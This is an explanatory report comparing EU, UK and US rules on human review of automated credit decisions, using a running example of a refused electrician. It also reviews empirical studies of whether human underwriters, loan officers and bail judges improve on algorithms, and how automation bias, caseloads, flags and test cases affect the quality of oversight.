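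If the review was meaningful, Article 22C gives the electrician no right to another review. She can still correct her data, complain to the bank and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms. If the review was a formality, she has all the rights in Article 22C, but the bank is unlikely to have told her about them if it thinks the rules don't apply because its underwriter was involved.

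The same process can produce both kinds of decision. The ICO's work on recruitment describes a manager who carefully weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. An underwriter could likewise read a file closely before approving a loan but barely look at one before refusing. The ICO has found that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026).

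These criteria are not final. The ICO published them for consultation on 31 March 2026, and they will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

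AI agents will make the test harder to apply, and the regulator opened a call for evidence on them in October. The regulator cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging control, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). An underwriter who approves an agent's final recommendation would presumably still have to consider the data behind it.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

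A US lender can refuse the electrician's application automatically, and no general federal rule entitles her to have a person reconsider the decision. Her main protection is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The lender must normally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

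Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if she can't see how they relate to repayment. If an underwriter refuses a loan that the model recommended, the notice must give the underwriter's real reasons. These rules require a human reviewer to report the reasons accurately, but not to reconsider the decision.

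The official commentary on Regulation B says lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. So "insufficient income" would probably be enough if income was the real reason. The electrician would learn from the notice that her income was the problem, but not which income figure the lender had used or what figure would have qualified her for the loan.

She could send her tax returns anyway, and many lenders would probably read them because they want good borrowers. She could also apply again with the correct income. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute errors in a credit bureau's files, but her error was on the lender's form. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business credit, so she would still have some protection when borrowing for a van, though some of the notice rules differ.

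The Act itself requires specific reasons, so only Congress can abolish that duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, can change the details of the notice.

Some states are moving closer to the European approach. California's rules on automated decision-making technology impose duties from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Under these rules, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules may have little effect on bank lending because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions.

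### Why a signature is not enough

If the clerk who signs every decision at the small lender cannot approve anyone the score rejects, the lender would refuse exactly the same people without her signature. Article 22 and its UK replacement treat decisions differently when a person takes part because that person can respond to facts the system missed. A clerk with no power to change the result can't do that, however carefully she reads the file.

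A formal right to override the system may not be enough either, because a bank could write one into its procedures and then mark down underwriters who use it. In 2019 the ICO warned, according to Data Protection Report (2019), that reviewers need both the authority to override the system and confidence that their employer will not penalise them for doing so. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated.

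If a model gives the right recommendation in 95 of 100 files, a careful underwriter should agree with it about 95 times, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. Records of which documents an underwriter opened, what she asked the applicant and why she agreed can help show whether she reviewed the files or just clicked through them. The law sets no minimum time for a review, but an underwriter who has to hurry will find it harder to show that she considered the relevant data.

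When the signature fails the test, the lender has made an automated decision, often without the safeguards it owed the applicant. In the EU it may also have broken the ban in Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.)

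That case concerned drivers rather than borrowers. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that between 2020 and 2022 Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, including some accused of taking detours to earn more. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (Nairametrics, 2026). Uber also said that people now review such decisions and that drivers can dispute them. Under the European tests, that defence would depend on what those reviewers can change.

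The table sets out what the electrician could demand in each system, and what the law expects of the person who reviews her case.

| Demand | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes, after a solely automated decision; under the new consumer credit rules, whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing | Yes, after a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | No general federal right |
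| A reason | How the lender actually used her data, in terms she can understand | The factors behind her own decision, without her having to ask | The specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request |
| An appeal | She can contest the decision; the consumer credit rules add a review of the assessment and the decision | She can contest a solely automated decision, with a response normally due within a month | No general federal right; she can dispute errors in a credit bureau's file |
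| Competence and authority in the reviewer | Authority and capability to change the decision, under EU guidelines; the AI Act adds competence and training from 2 December 2027 | Training, access to the relevant data and power to alter the outcome, under draft guidance | No general federal requirement |

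## Does human review improve lending decisions?

An underwriter can meet every legal test for a reviewer and still make lending decisions worse. She may read each file, understand the score and have full authority to reverse it, yet refuse applicants who would repay and approve others who would default. Whether her review counts as an improvement depends on what the bank compares her decisions with.

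A bank can compare underwriters with a model by sending half its applications to each and seeing which loans perform better. The result helps the bank decide whether to replace its underwriters, but it doesn't show whether they could improve on the model's score if they saw it. To find that out, the bank has to compare the model alone with the model plus overrides. Underwriters who do worse than the model on their own might still improve on its decisions, provided they override it only when they have relevant information that it doesn't use.

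The bank can also compare how overrides affect different groups of applicants. Overrides could raise its profit while turning away more good borrowers who are young, self-employed or from an ethnic minority.

### What a refused loan never shows

All these comparisons are subject to the selective labels problem. The bank learns the outcome of a case (its "label"), such as repayment or default, only for the applicants it approves.

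Suppose the electrician's bank has 1,000 applicants whom its model recommends approving, and underwriters refuse 200 of them. Of the 800 who get loans, 72 default, or 9%. The model had predicted 10% for the whole group, so the underwriters seem to have removed some bad risks. But whether they did depends on the 200 people who got nothing. With the bank's usual gain of £800 on a good loan and loss of £6,000 on a bad one, the possibilities include these:

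| Defaults if the 200 had borrowed | Default rate among them | Effect of refusing them on the bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14% | Saves £30,400 |
| 18 | 9% | Costs £37,600 |
| 8 | 4% | Costs £105,600 |

The bank's records are the same in every row. If 18 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the underwriters did no better than if they had chosen at random. If eight would have defaulted, the underwriters refused some of the safest applicants. The model's forecast of 10% implies 28 defaults, but the bank can't rely on that forecast to find out whether the model or the underwriters were right.

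Overrides are easier to judge when underwriters approve people whom the model would have refused, because the bank then sees how all of them repay.

Default rates are also a misleading way to compare underwriters who approve different shares of their applications. Someone who approves only the safest half will have a lower default rate than a colleague who approves 90%, even if the colleague is better at spotting risk.

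*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids both problems in a study of American bail judges. It compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so more lenient judges released similar defendants. The researchers use differences in defendants' misconduct between strict and lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below a given risk score had been released.

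A bank could do something similar by assigning files to underwriters at random. Suppose its most lenient underwriter approves nearly everyone the model recommends, and 8% of those borrowers default. That would suggest about 80 defaults in the group of 1,000, which is the row of the table that looks worst for her stricter colleagues. The method fails if all the underwriters refuse the same kinds of people, because then nobody at the bank has lent to them.

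### People against a machine in car lending

The strongest evidence on replacing underwriters comes from the experiment in *Rise of the Machines*. A large US car lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. It assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and around 140,000 became loans.

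The machine's 10.2% advantage in profit and 6.8% advantage in defaults are relative figures. In absolute terms, the lender earned a 26.4% return on loans that people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points more on the machine's loans. The default rate was about 23.5% for loans that people underwrote and 1.6 points lower for the machine's.

Part of the extra profit came from interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points higher on average for the machine's loans. Borrowers paid that part, so the lender's gain overstates the combined benefit to lender and borrowers. But higher rates alone can't explain the result, because the machine's borrowers also defaulted less.

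A preliminary draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), suggests why human underwriters may have charged too little. Car dealers arranged the loans and invited bids from several lenders. The underwriters earned a monthly commission, which gave them a reason to win business with low rates, while the lender bore the loss if a borrower defaulted.

Loans near one of the lender's limits support this explanation. The lender restricted lending to high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, and human-underwritten loans clustered just below that limit. The machine earned no commission, and after 36 months its loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human-underwritten ones.

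Random assignment made the applications comparable but not the resulting loans, because people and the machine each chose whom to fund and dealers then chose among the bids. The study has no outcomes for applicants the lender refused or lost to a rival. According to Jansen and colleagues, people and the machine made roughly the same number of loans, so it is less likely that the machine had fewer defaults merely because it was stricter. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. For about 19,000 loans that needed no estimate, the machine's advantage was 2.5 points, close to the main result.

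These were subprime loans to people with poor credit records, at an average interest rate of 19.3%. The underwriters worked through dealers, who sometimes passed on extra information about a borrower. A salaried underwriter who can phone the electrician might do better against a machine than these underwriters did. The experiment is also weak evidence about human review as most banks practise it, because the underwriters were an alternative to the machine and did not check its recommendations.

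### Letting lenders adjust a score

In late 2018, Costello and colleagues tested the effect of adding human judgment to a model. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. All of them already received a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer from a company called Credit2B, which used a neural network, a kind of machine-learning model. The researchers gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider to move the recommended limit up or down. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

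With the slider, lenders' deviation from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than in the other group. They moved credit between customers through many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. This suggests that they used the slider mainly to give more credit to customers they thought the model had underrated.

On average, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among the slider group's customers than among the others'. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) describes the results as larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders.

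But the improvement in credit risk came only from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider group had worse credit risk but a larger rise in orders. A supplier might reasonably accept more risk for more orders, though this would be a mistake by the standard of a model that only predicts late payment.

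Trade credit reduces the selective labels problem, since a supplier that halves a customer's limit still sees whether the customer repays the credit it does get. But the experiment only compared more discretion with less, because even lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation. The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared. The loans were short-term and normally carried no interest, unlike the electrician's. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

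### Loan officers with the final say

The Chinese lender described earlier is closer to an ordinary bank, because its officers see a recommendation and then decide. On average they earned slightly less than the system would have, but Chen and colleagues found that the results varied widely. Across the middle half of loans, the officers' effect on profit spanned a range of more than 6 percentage points. Most of this variation came from changes to the amount lent, and less came from changes to the interest rate or the length of the loan.

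When officers approved loans that the system had refused, the company could see how those loans turned out, which makes these decisions especially informative. Facts from the interview raised profit more in these cases than when officer and system agreed, but fatigue and complicated applications also did more damage. Overriding a refusal seems to take more effort than accepting an approval, so officers could contribute more but also had more opportunities to make mistakes.

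The study covers only approved loans. Its results leave out cases where an officer refused an applicant the system rated well, just as the 200 refused applicants were missing from the results in the example. The company did not randomly assign loans to officers or to the system, so the average loss of 0.5% is less certain than the figure from car lending.

The Chinese study offers some recent evidence on reviewers who work with language models. The system in the study uses language models and image recognition for part of its analysis, and officers receive the resulting report before they meet the applicant. But the results are for the whole system, which relies mainly on more conventional machine learning, so they can't show whether an officer would do better or worse with a report written entirely by a language model.

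How officers approach a recommendation may also affect their results. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, found that encouraging loan officers to question the AI made their decisions more accurate and fairer, and in some cases benefited both lenders and borrowers, according to ASU News. This is evidence that active review beats passive review, but a bank choosing between active review and no review would still need to compare its officers' decisions with those of the AI alone.

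### Are most overrides no better than random?

*Unequal Uncertainty* says evidence shows that most "lender overrides" are either no better than random or systematically favour groups that are already advantaged. The only source it cites for this claim is the study by Angelova and colleagues, which is about bail judges, not lenders.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who saw an algorithm's risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct, such as missing a court date or being arrested again, by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with an algorithm that released the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

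The first part of the claim is accurate for these judges, but the part about advantaged groups has much weaker support. The study's abstract and introduction report no finding that most overrides favour such groups. They do report that less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and that the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did so on fairness as well as accuracy.

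The bail results are still a warning for lenders, because underwriters and bail judges both predict how people will behave and see outcomes for only some of them. But a bail judge's only legal task is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A lender can also change the loan amount or price, and may accept a risky customer to win future business.

The large differences in skill between judges may matter more to a bank than their average performance. Skilled and unskilled judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. If underwriters vary as much, a bank can't keep the good overrides and avoid the bad ones by banning or allowing them all.

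A bank could try to identify its best underwriters from their results, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose an underwriter approves 200 applicants whom the model would refuse. The model predicted that 14% of them would default, and 10% do. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the bank could barely distinguish her results from the model's prediction. At one such override a day, she would need about ten months to make 200, and the bank would then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default.

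Angelova and colleagues review research in other fields and find it mixed. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. When doctors departed from guidelines on a heart-rhythm disorder, they usually had no measurable justification. But patients who were doctors or doctors' close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

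### Do overrides treat some groups worse?

There is less evidence on how human review affects different groups than on how it affects profit, and some of it also comes from bail decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency to judges, the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores widened, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did.

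A gap like this can appear at a bank even if no underwriter treats two groups differently. Suppose underwriters at one branch approve 90% of the applicants the model recommends approving, whatever their race, and underwriters at another approve 70%. If 80% of the recommended white applicants use the first branch and 80% of the recommended Black applicants use the second, the bank approves 86% of the recommended white applicants and 74% of the recommended Black applicants. Reviewing each branch separately would not reveal this gap.

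The choice of which cases to send to people can also affect groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers a system that hides its prediction when it is unsure and leaves the decision to a person. Models tend to be less sure about applicants from groups with little credit history, so these applicants would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. The paper argues that showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer in the UK, despite the risk that loan officers would override it out of prejudice. Its legal analysis uses an invented lender, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how often it does.

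Some studies cited in *Rise of the Machines* found that lenders that rely on algorithms discriminate less than traditional lenders. Jansen and colleagues point out that such comparisons are difficult because the two kinds of lender attract different customers and differ in other ways. The gap in discrimination may be due to the algorithms or to these other differences.

Selective labels make unfair refusals particularly hard to find. Suppose the women a bank approves default at 6% and the men at 9%. Underwriters may have held women to a stricter standard and refused some who were safer than some of the men they approved. But a single standard could produce the same figures if more of the women were very safe to begin with. To tell these explanations apart, the bank needs to know how often applicants near the cut-off would default, but underwriters refuse those applicants most often.

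### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in what people knew, what they had reason to aim for and where the model was weak.

| Study | What people could add | What they had reason to aim for | Where the model was weak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rise of the Machines*, car loans | Occasional information from dealers | Winning loans, for commission | Little sign of weakness, even on risky loans | Machine better |
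| Costello and colleagues, trade credit | Knowledge from dealing with the customer | Repayment and sales | Private companies with little public information | More discretion helped with those companies |
| Chen and colleagues, small-business loans | A 30-minute interview | Approval targets, later also low defaults | Refused too many applicants after a cap on interest rates | People slightly worse on average |
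| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Facts about the defendant, such as health and money | Low misconduct, as the law requires | Facts missing from its data | Most judges worse, 10% better |

Extra knowledge helps only if people use it well, and the bail study tested whether judges did. The researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate each group of judges, using only recorded data. The skilled judges beat their imitation, so they were probably using relevant facts that the data lacked. The less skilled judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the other things they considered mostly added noise. They gave too much weight to facts like an out-of-state address, and became harsher after a different defendant committed a serious crime. In the survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money.

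An underwriter who phones the electrician could similarly find the error in her income or come away with only an impression of her accent. The trade-credit result suggests that such calls are most useful when little about the borrower is on record. They may also become less useful as models take in more data, since even a social media account removed the benefit of the slider.

The way underwriters were paid probably explains part of the machine's advantage in car lending. If the lender had paid them according to repayment instead of the loans they won, they might have charged more and approved fewer risky borrowers near the 125% line. But pay can't explain all of the advantage, because the machine also did better on loans that were hard to assess.

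Whether human review helps depends partly on the model's accuracy, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to reverse by mistake. A reviewer might catch half of a model's errors but wrongly reverse 4% of its correct answers. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, she fixes ten errors and adds about three. If it is right in 95, at the same rates she fixes two or three errors and adds about four, so her review makes the decisions slightly worse overall.

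Human reviewers may become less careful as the AI they review improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. Some received AI recommendations, and the quality of the AI varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The experiment concerned hiring, but a bank that improves its credit model could plausibly see the same effect.

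Lenders' models have probably improved since the car-loan and trade-credit experiments began in 2013 and 2018. If so, their results may overstate how much a reviewer can add by looking at the same data as the model. The results are a better guide to the value of facts the model still doesn't have.

A model's quality can also fall suddenly. Khoei studies US car loans from before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Lenders tended to automate decisions above certain credit scores and leave those below to people, so similar borrowers on either side of the line can be compared. Automated underwriting did better in stable times, but people did better once the pandemic began. This may explain why some lenders still leave most decisions to people despite automation's strong performance. The evidence is weaker than the car-lending experiment because borrowers were not assigned to either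 side of the line at random. But that experiment's data end in July 2019, so it could not have shown the effect of such a shock.

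## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

A reviewer can catch many of a model's errors and still make its decisions worse overall. Suppose reviewers at the electrician's bank check 10,000 refusals before they take effect. Of these, 300 are wrong, meaning the bank would have approved the applicant if it had known the true facts. The reviewers spend four minutes on each file. They reverse 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones.

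This gives 180 good reversals and 485 bad ones in 667 hours, so review lowers the share of correct decisions from 97% to about 94%.

The bank could instead review only the 1,500 refusals closest to the cut-off. If these include 200 of the errors and the reviewers are equally accurate, they would correctly reverse 120 refusals and wrongly reverse 65 in 100 hours.

### When review pays

Review pays when

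e·h·B > (1 − e)·f·C + r

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, h and f are the shares of wrong and right refusals that reviewers reverse, B is the gain from a right reversal, C is the cost of a wrong one, and r is the cost of reviewing a case.

Suppose a good reversal brings in a borrower like the electrician, whose 9% chance of default gives the bank an expected profit of £188, while a bad one brings in a borrower with a 14% chance of default and an expected loss of £152. Four minutes of a reviewer's time costs £2.

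| | All 10,000 refusals | The 1,500 nearest the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are wrong | 3% | 13% |
| Gain per case from good reversals | £3.38 | £15.04 |
| Cost per case, including review time | £9.37 | £8.59 |
| Total effect on the bank's profit | Loses £59,880 | Gains £9,680 |

With these figures, review pays only if at least 8% of the refusals are wrong.

The result also depends on whose gains the bank counts. If it includes the borrower's gains and losses, using the earlier figures, B rises to £372 and C falls to £88. Reviewing all 10,000 refusals would then produce a combined gain of about £4,000. This gain disappears if the risk on the wrongly approved borrowers is even slightly above 14%, but it shows that a bank looking only at its own profit can undervalue review.

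### Ability and caution

Reviewers' results can change because they get better at telling wrong refusals from right ones, or because they become more willing to reverse them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability, called "sensitivity", from the willingness, called "response bias". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. To study unfair outputs this way, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

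The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. For the bank's reviewers, d′ is about 1.9. The first three rows of this table keep it there and change only how much evidence reviewers want before they reverse a refusal.

| Reviewers | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Good reversals | Bad reversals |
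|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 180 | 485 |
| More cautious | 33% | 1% | 100 | 97 |
| Less cautious | 73% | 10% | 219 | 970 |
| Better informed (d′ of 3) | 75% | 1% | 225 | 97 |

If a bank tells its reviewers to be careful with overrides, they will make fewer bad reversals but miss more errors. To improve on both, they need better evidence, such as tax returns, or more skill in using the evidence they have.

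A European Commission experiment suggests that reviewers' main problem can be low sensitivity to biased advice, rather than reluctance to overrule the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Using a "fair" AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

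*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from recruiting. On the study's measure of gender fairness, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 by themselves and 0.791 after recruiters chose among them. But recruiters who searched without AI scored 0.813.

### What makes reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is largely a problem of attention. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list causes including tiredness, heavy workloads, complex tasks, poor training and the way a screen presents information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a score, shifting their own judgments towards it. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.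 The same work cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

People can also show algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A bank that warns its underwriters about automation bias could lead them to wrongly overturn more of the algorithm's decisions.

When errors are rare, reviewers also have little chance to learn what one looks like. In the example, a reviewer reads about 33 files for each wrong refusal. When she reverses a refusal, she is right only 27% of the time. If she finds out how those loans turn out, she may reasonably conclude that she should trust the model more. This is one explanation for the earlier finding that recruiters paid less attention when their AI was better. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need over time. *Design Considerations for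 Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists de-skilling among the unintended effects of automation.

Time pressure limits what a reviewer can find. In four minutes, she can read the score and check that the form is complete. She probably can't compare a year of account transactions with the stated income, a comparison that might have revealed the electrician's mistake. The Chinese loan officers described earlier also added less value when they were tired.

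Research cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* found that explanations make people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it is correct, so a system that explains its recommendation doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch errors. If the electrician's file lists "low income relative to the loan" as the reason to decline, the underwriter has a plausible reason to agree but no reason to doubt the income figure.

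The FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, published in February 2025, used an online experiment to test whether explanations helped consumers notice errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Listing the data the algorithm used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Underwriters might do better than consumers, but a bank shouldn't assume that showing reviewers more information will help them find mistakes like the electrician's.

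Many firms also make it easier to agree with a model than to disagree. Suppose an underwriter has 22 minutes for each file and can accept a recommendation with one click, but needs ten minutes to write a justification for reversing it. She has a good reason to accept when she is unsure. If she approves an applicant against the model's advice and he defaults, the loss is attributed to her, whereas nobody is likely to find out if she wrongly agrees to refuse him. This makes her more cautious about reversing recommendations without making her any better at recognising errors.

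### Sending fewer cases to people

Reviewing only uncertain cases improved the result in the example because errors were more common near the cut-off. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a lending case study that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But in the car-lending experiment, people did much worse than the machine on complex loans. If reviewers reversed only 40% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones among the 1,500 uncertain cases in the example, they would correct 80 wrong refusals but overturn 130 right ones. The bank would lose about £7,700 instead of gaining £9,700.

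Banks therefore need to measure how well their reviewers do on the cases they actually send them.

They also need the right measure of uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* uses entropy, which for a default probability of p is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches a maximum of 1 when p is 50%. That suits a model that picks whichever outcome is more likely, but a lender's cut-off is usually much lower than 50%. An applicant at 30% has an entropy of 0.88, while one at 12% has an entropy of 0.53. If the cut-off is near 12%, the bank would clearly refuse the first applicant but could go either way on the second, so distance from the cut-off is a better guide to which files to review.

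Even then, some errors will be far from the cut-off. In the example, 100 wrong refusals are among the 8,500 files that nobody reads. If the electrician had entered £150 a month instead of £1,500, the model might have given her such a high probability of default that the bank refused her automatically. A random check of 500 unread files would find about six wrong refusals if reviewers caught every one in the sample. Most wrong refusals would remain uncorrected, but the check could show the bank that its application form causes mistakes.

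### Warning the reviewer or hiding the prediction

Once a bank has identified which predictions are uncertain, it has to decide what to show reviewers. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares two options. In "selective friction", the reviewer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. In "selective abstention", the system withholds the prediction and the reviewer decides without it.

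Abstention stops the reviewer from anchoring on a doubtful prediction, but it also removes information that can improve a close decision. Friction keeps the prediction and gives her a reason to slow down. But people often struggle to interpret uncertainty, and a flag that appears on every other file will soon lose its effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that the benefits of confidence scores and of training seem inconsistent.

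Either design can discriminate, because uncertain predictions are more common for some groups than for others. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The firm can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

With abstention, the disadvantage begins before anyone makes a decision, because more applicants from those groups go to manual review. The lender could argue that it wants to avoid errors, but it would have to show that unaided officers make fewer of them. It would also have to explain why it didn't use a less discriminatory option, such as recalibrating the model or adding a flag. Its position is particularly weak if the model is uncertain about a group only because the lender calibrated it badly.

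With friction, all applicants go through the same process, and the risk comes from how officers respond to the flag. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and flags 300 in the first group and 100 in the second. If officers refuse a fifth of the flagged applicants in each group, 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second lose a loan, even though no officer treats the groups differently. Some officers may also read a flag as a mark against the applicant.

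Friction is probably the safer choice legally, but *Unequal Uncertainty* leaves open whether it improves decisions. A lender that uses flags should therefore compare how often officers override flagged recommendations in each group. If the overrides harm one group, the lender may need to change or drop the flag.

### Judging the file before seeing the score

A bank can also reduce anchoring by asking the underwriter to record her own view before it shows her the score. She might look at the electrician's account transactions and estimate an income of £2,400 a month. If she then saw a score based on £1,500, she would have a reason to investigate.

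The most relevant experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), tested a related design. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some got no AI help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence for different answers without seeing a recommendation.

Recommendations made participants more willing to say that a theme was present, and adding an explanation strengthened this effect. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. The recommendations therefore changed the kinds of mistakes people made, which a bank that tracked only accuracy would miss. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold for reporting a theme similar to that of people with no AI help.

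They also took longer, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle against 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. A similar increase would raise the time for the 1,500 files from 100 hours to about 168, which may be practical for a small set of cases. The study is weak evidence for lending, though, because participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. Benk and Miller also didn't test people who gave an answer before seeing the AI's. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds still shifted, so the same may happen to experienced underwriters.

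### Test cases and caseload limits

A bank rarely knows which of its refusals are wrong, but it can test reviewers with errors it plants itself. It could take files in which the correct decision is clear, change an income figure or a repayment record, and add them to the normal queue. A reviewer who catches 60 of 100 such errors has a catch rate of about 60%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. She would have to read more than 3,300 ordinary files to come across 100 real errors, and even then the bank might not know which they were.

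Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest a similar test. Reviewers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected its errors. The paper proposes this test but does not trial it, and running it would take money and expertise. Test files measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error the bank thought to include. The bank should also mix in correct files, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

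Test cases could also help a bank set a limit on caseloads. The bank could give the same reviewers four, ten and twenty minutes per file and count the errors they catch. Langer and colleagues mention maximum durations for oversight work as something an auditor might check, though they don't propose a number. The right limit probably differs between fraud alerts and loan applications.

Lowering reviewers' caseloads costs less when they review only selected cases. If the bank spent the original 667 hours on the 1,500 files near the cut-off, reviewers would have almost 27 minutes for each. That is enough time to read the transactions and phone the applicant, but the longer reviews would need to produce enough extra good reversals to cover their cost.

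### Records and authority

A bank that logs overrides can check whether the applicants its reviewers approved later repaid, but it learns nothing from the log about the refusals that reviewers wrongly left in place. In the example, 120 of the 9,335 refusals that remain after review are wrong. A second reviewer who carefully examined 500 of the remaining refusals, chosen at random, would find about six errors.

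*Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording whether reviewers agreed with the AI, and their reasons either way. This would remove the incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork. The paper calls it probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but says researchers still need to find out what kind of record improves decisions. A question such as "Which document did you use to check the income?" might reveal that a reviewer didn't check it, while a box labeled "I agree with the score" would add little.

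The log is also useful to people who never review individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which staff look for patterns and change the system. If 40 of the 180 good reversals involve self-employed people who misread the income box, the bank should make the box clearer. Reviewers would then have 40 fewer errors to find, and the change would also help applicants whose errors they would have missed.

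None of this helps if reviewers can't act on what they find. If the bank's managers must approve every reversal and reject half at random, the share of wrong refusals corrected falls from 60% to 30%. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes. But authority to reverse decisions also lets poor reviewers do more damage, so a bank should use test cases and repayments to check their work.

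### Why the duty to make reviewers aware is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act requires suppliers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bank controls many causes of that bias, including workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that banks and other users should share the duty for the causes they control.

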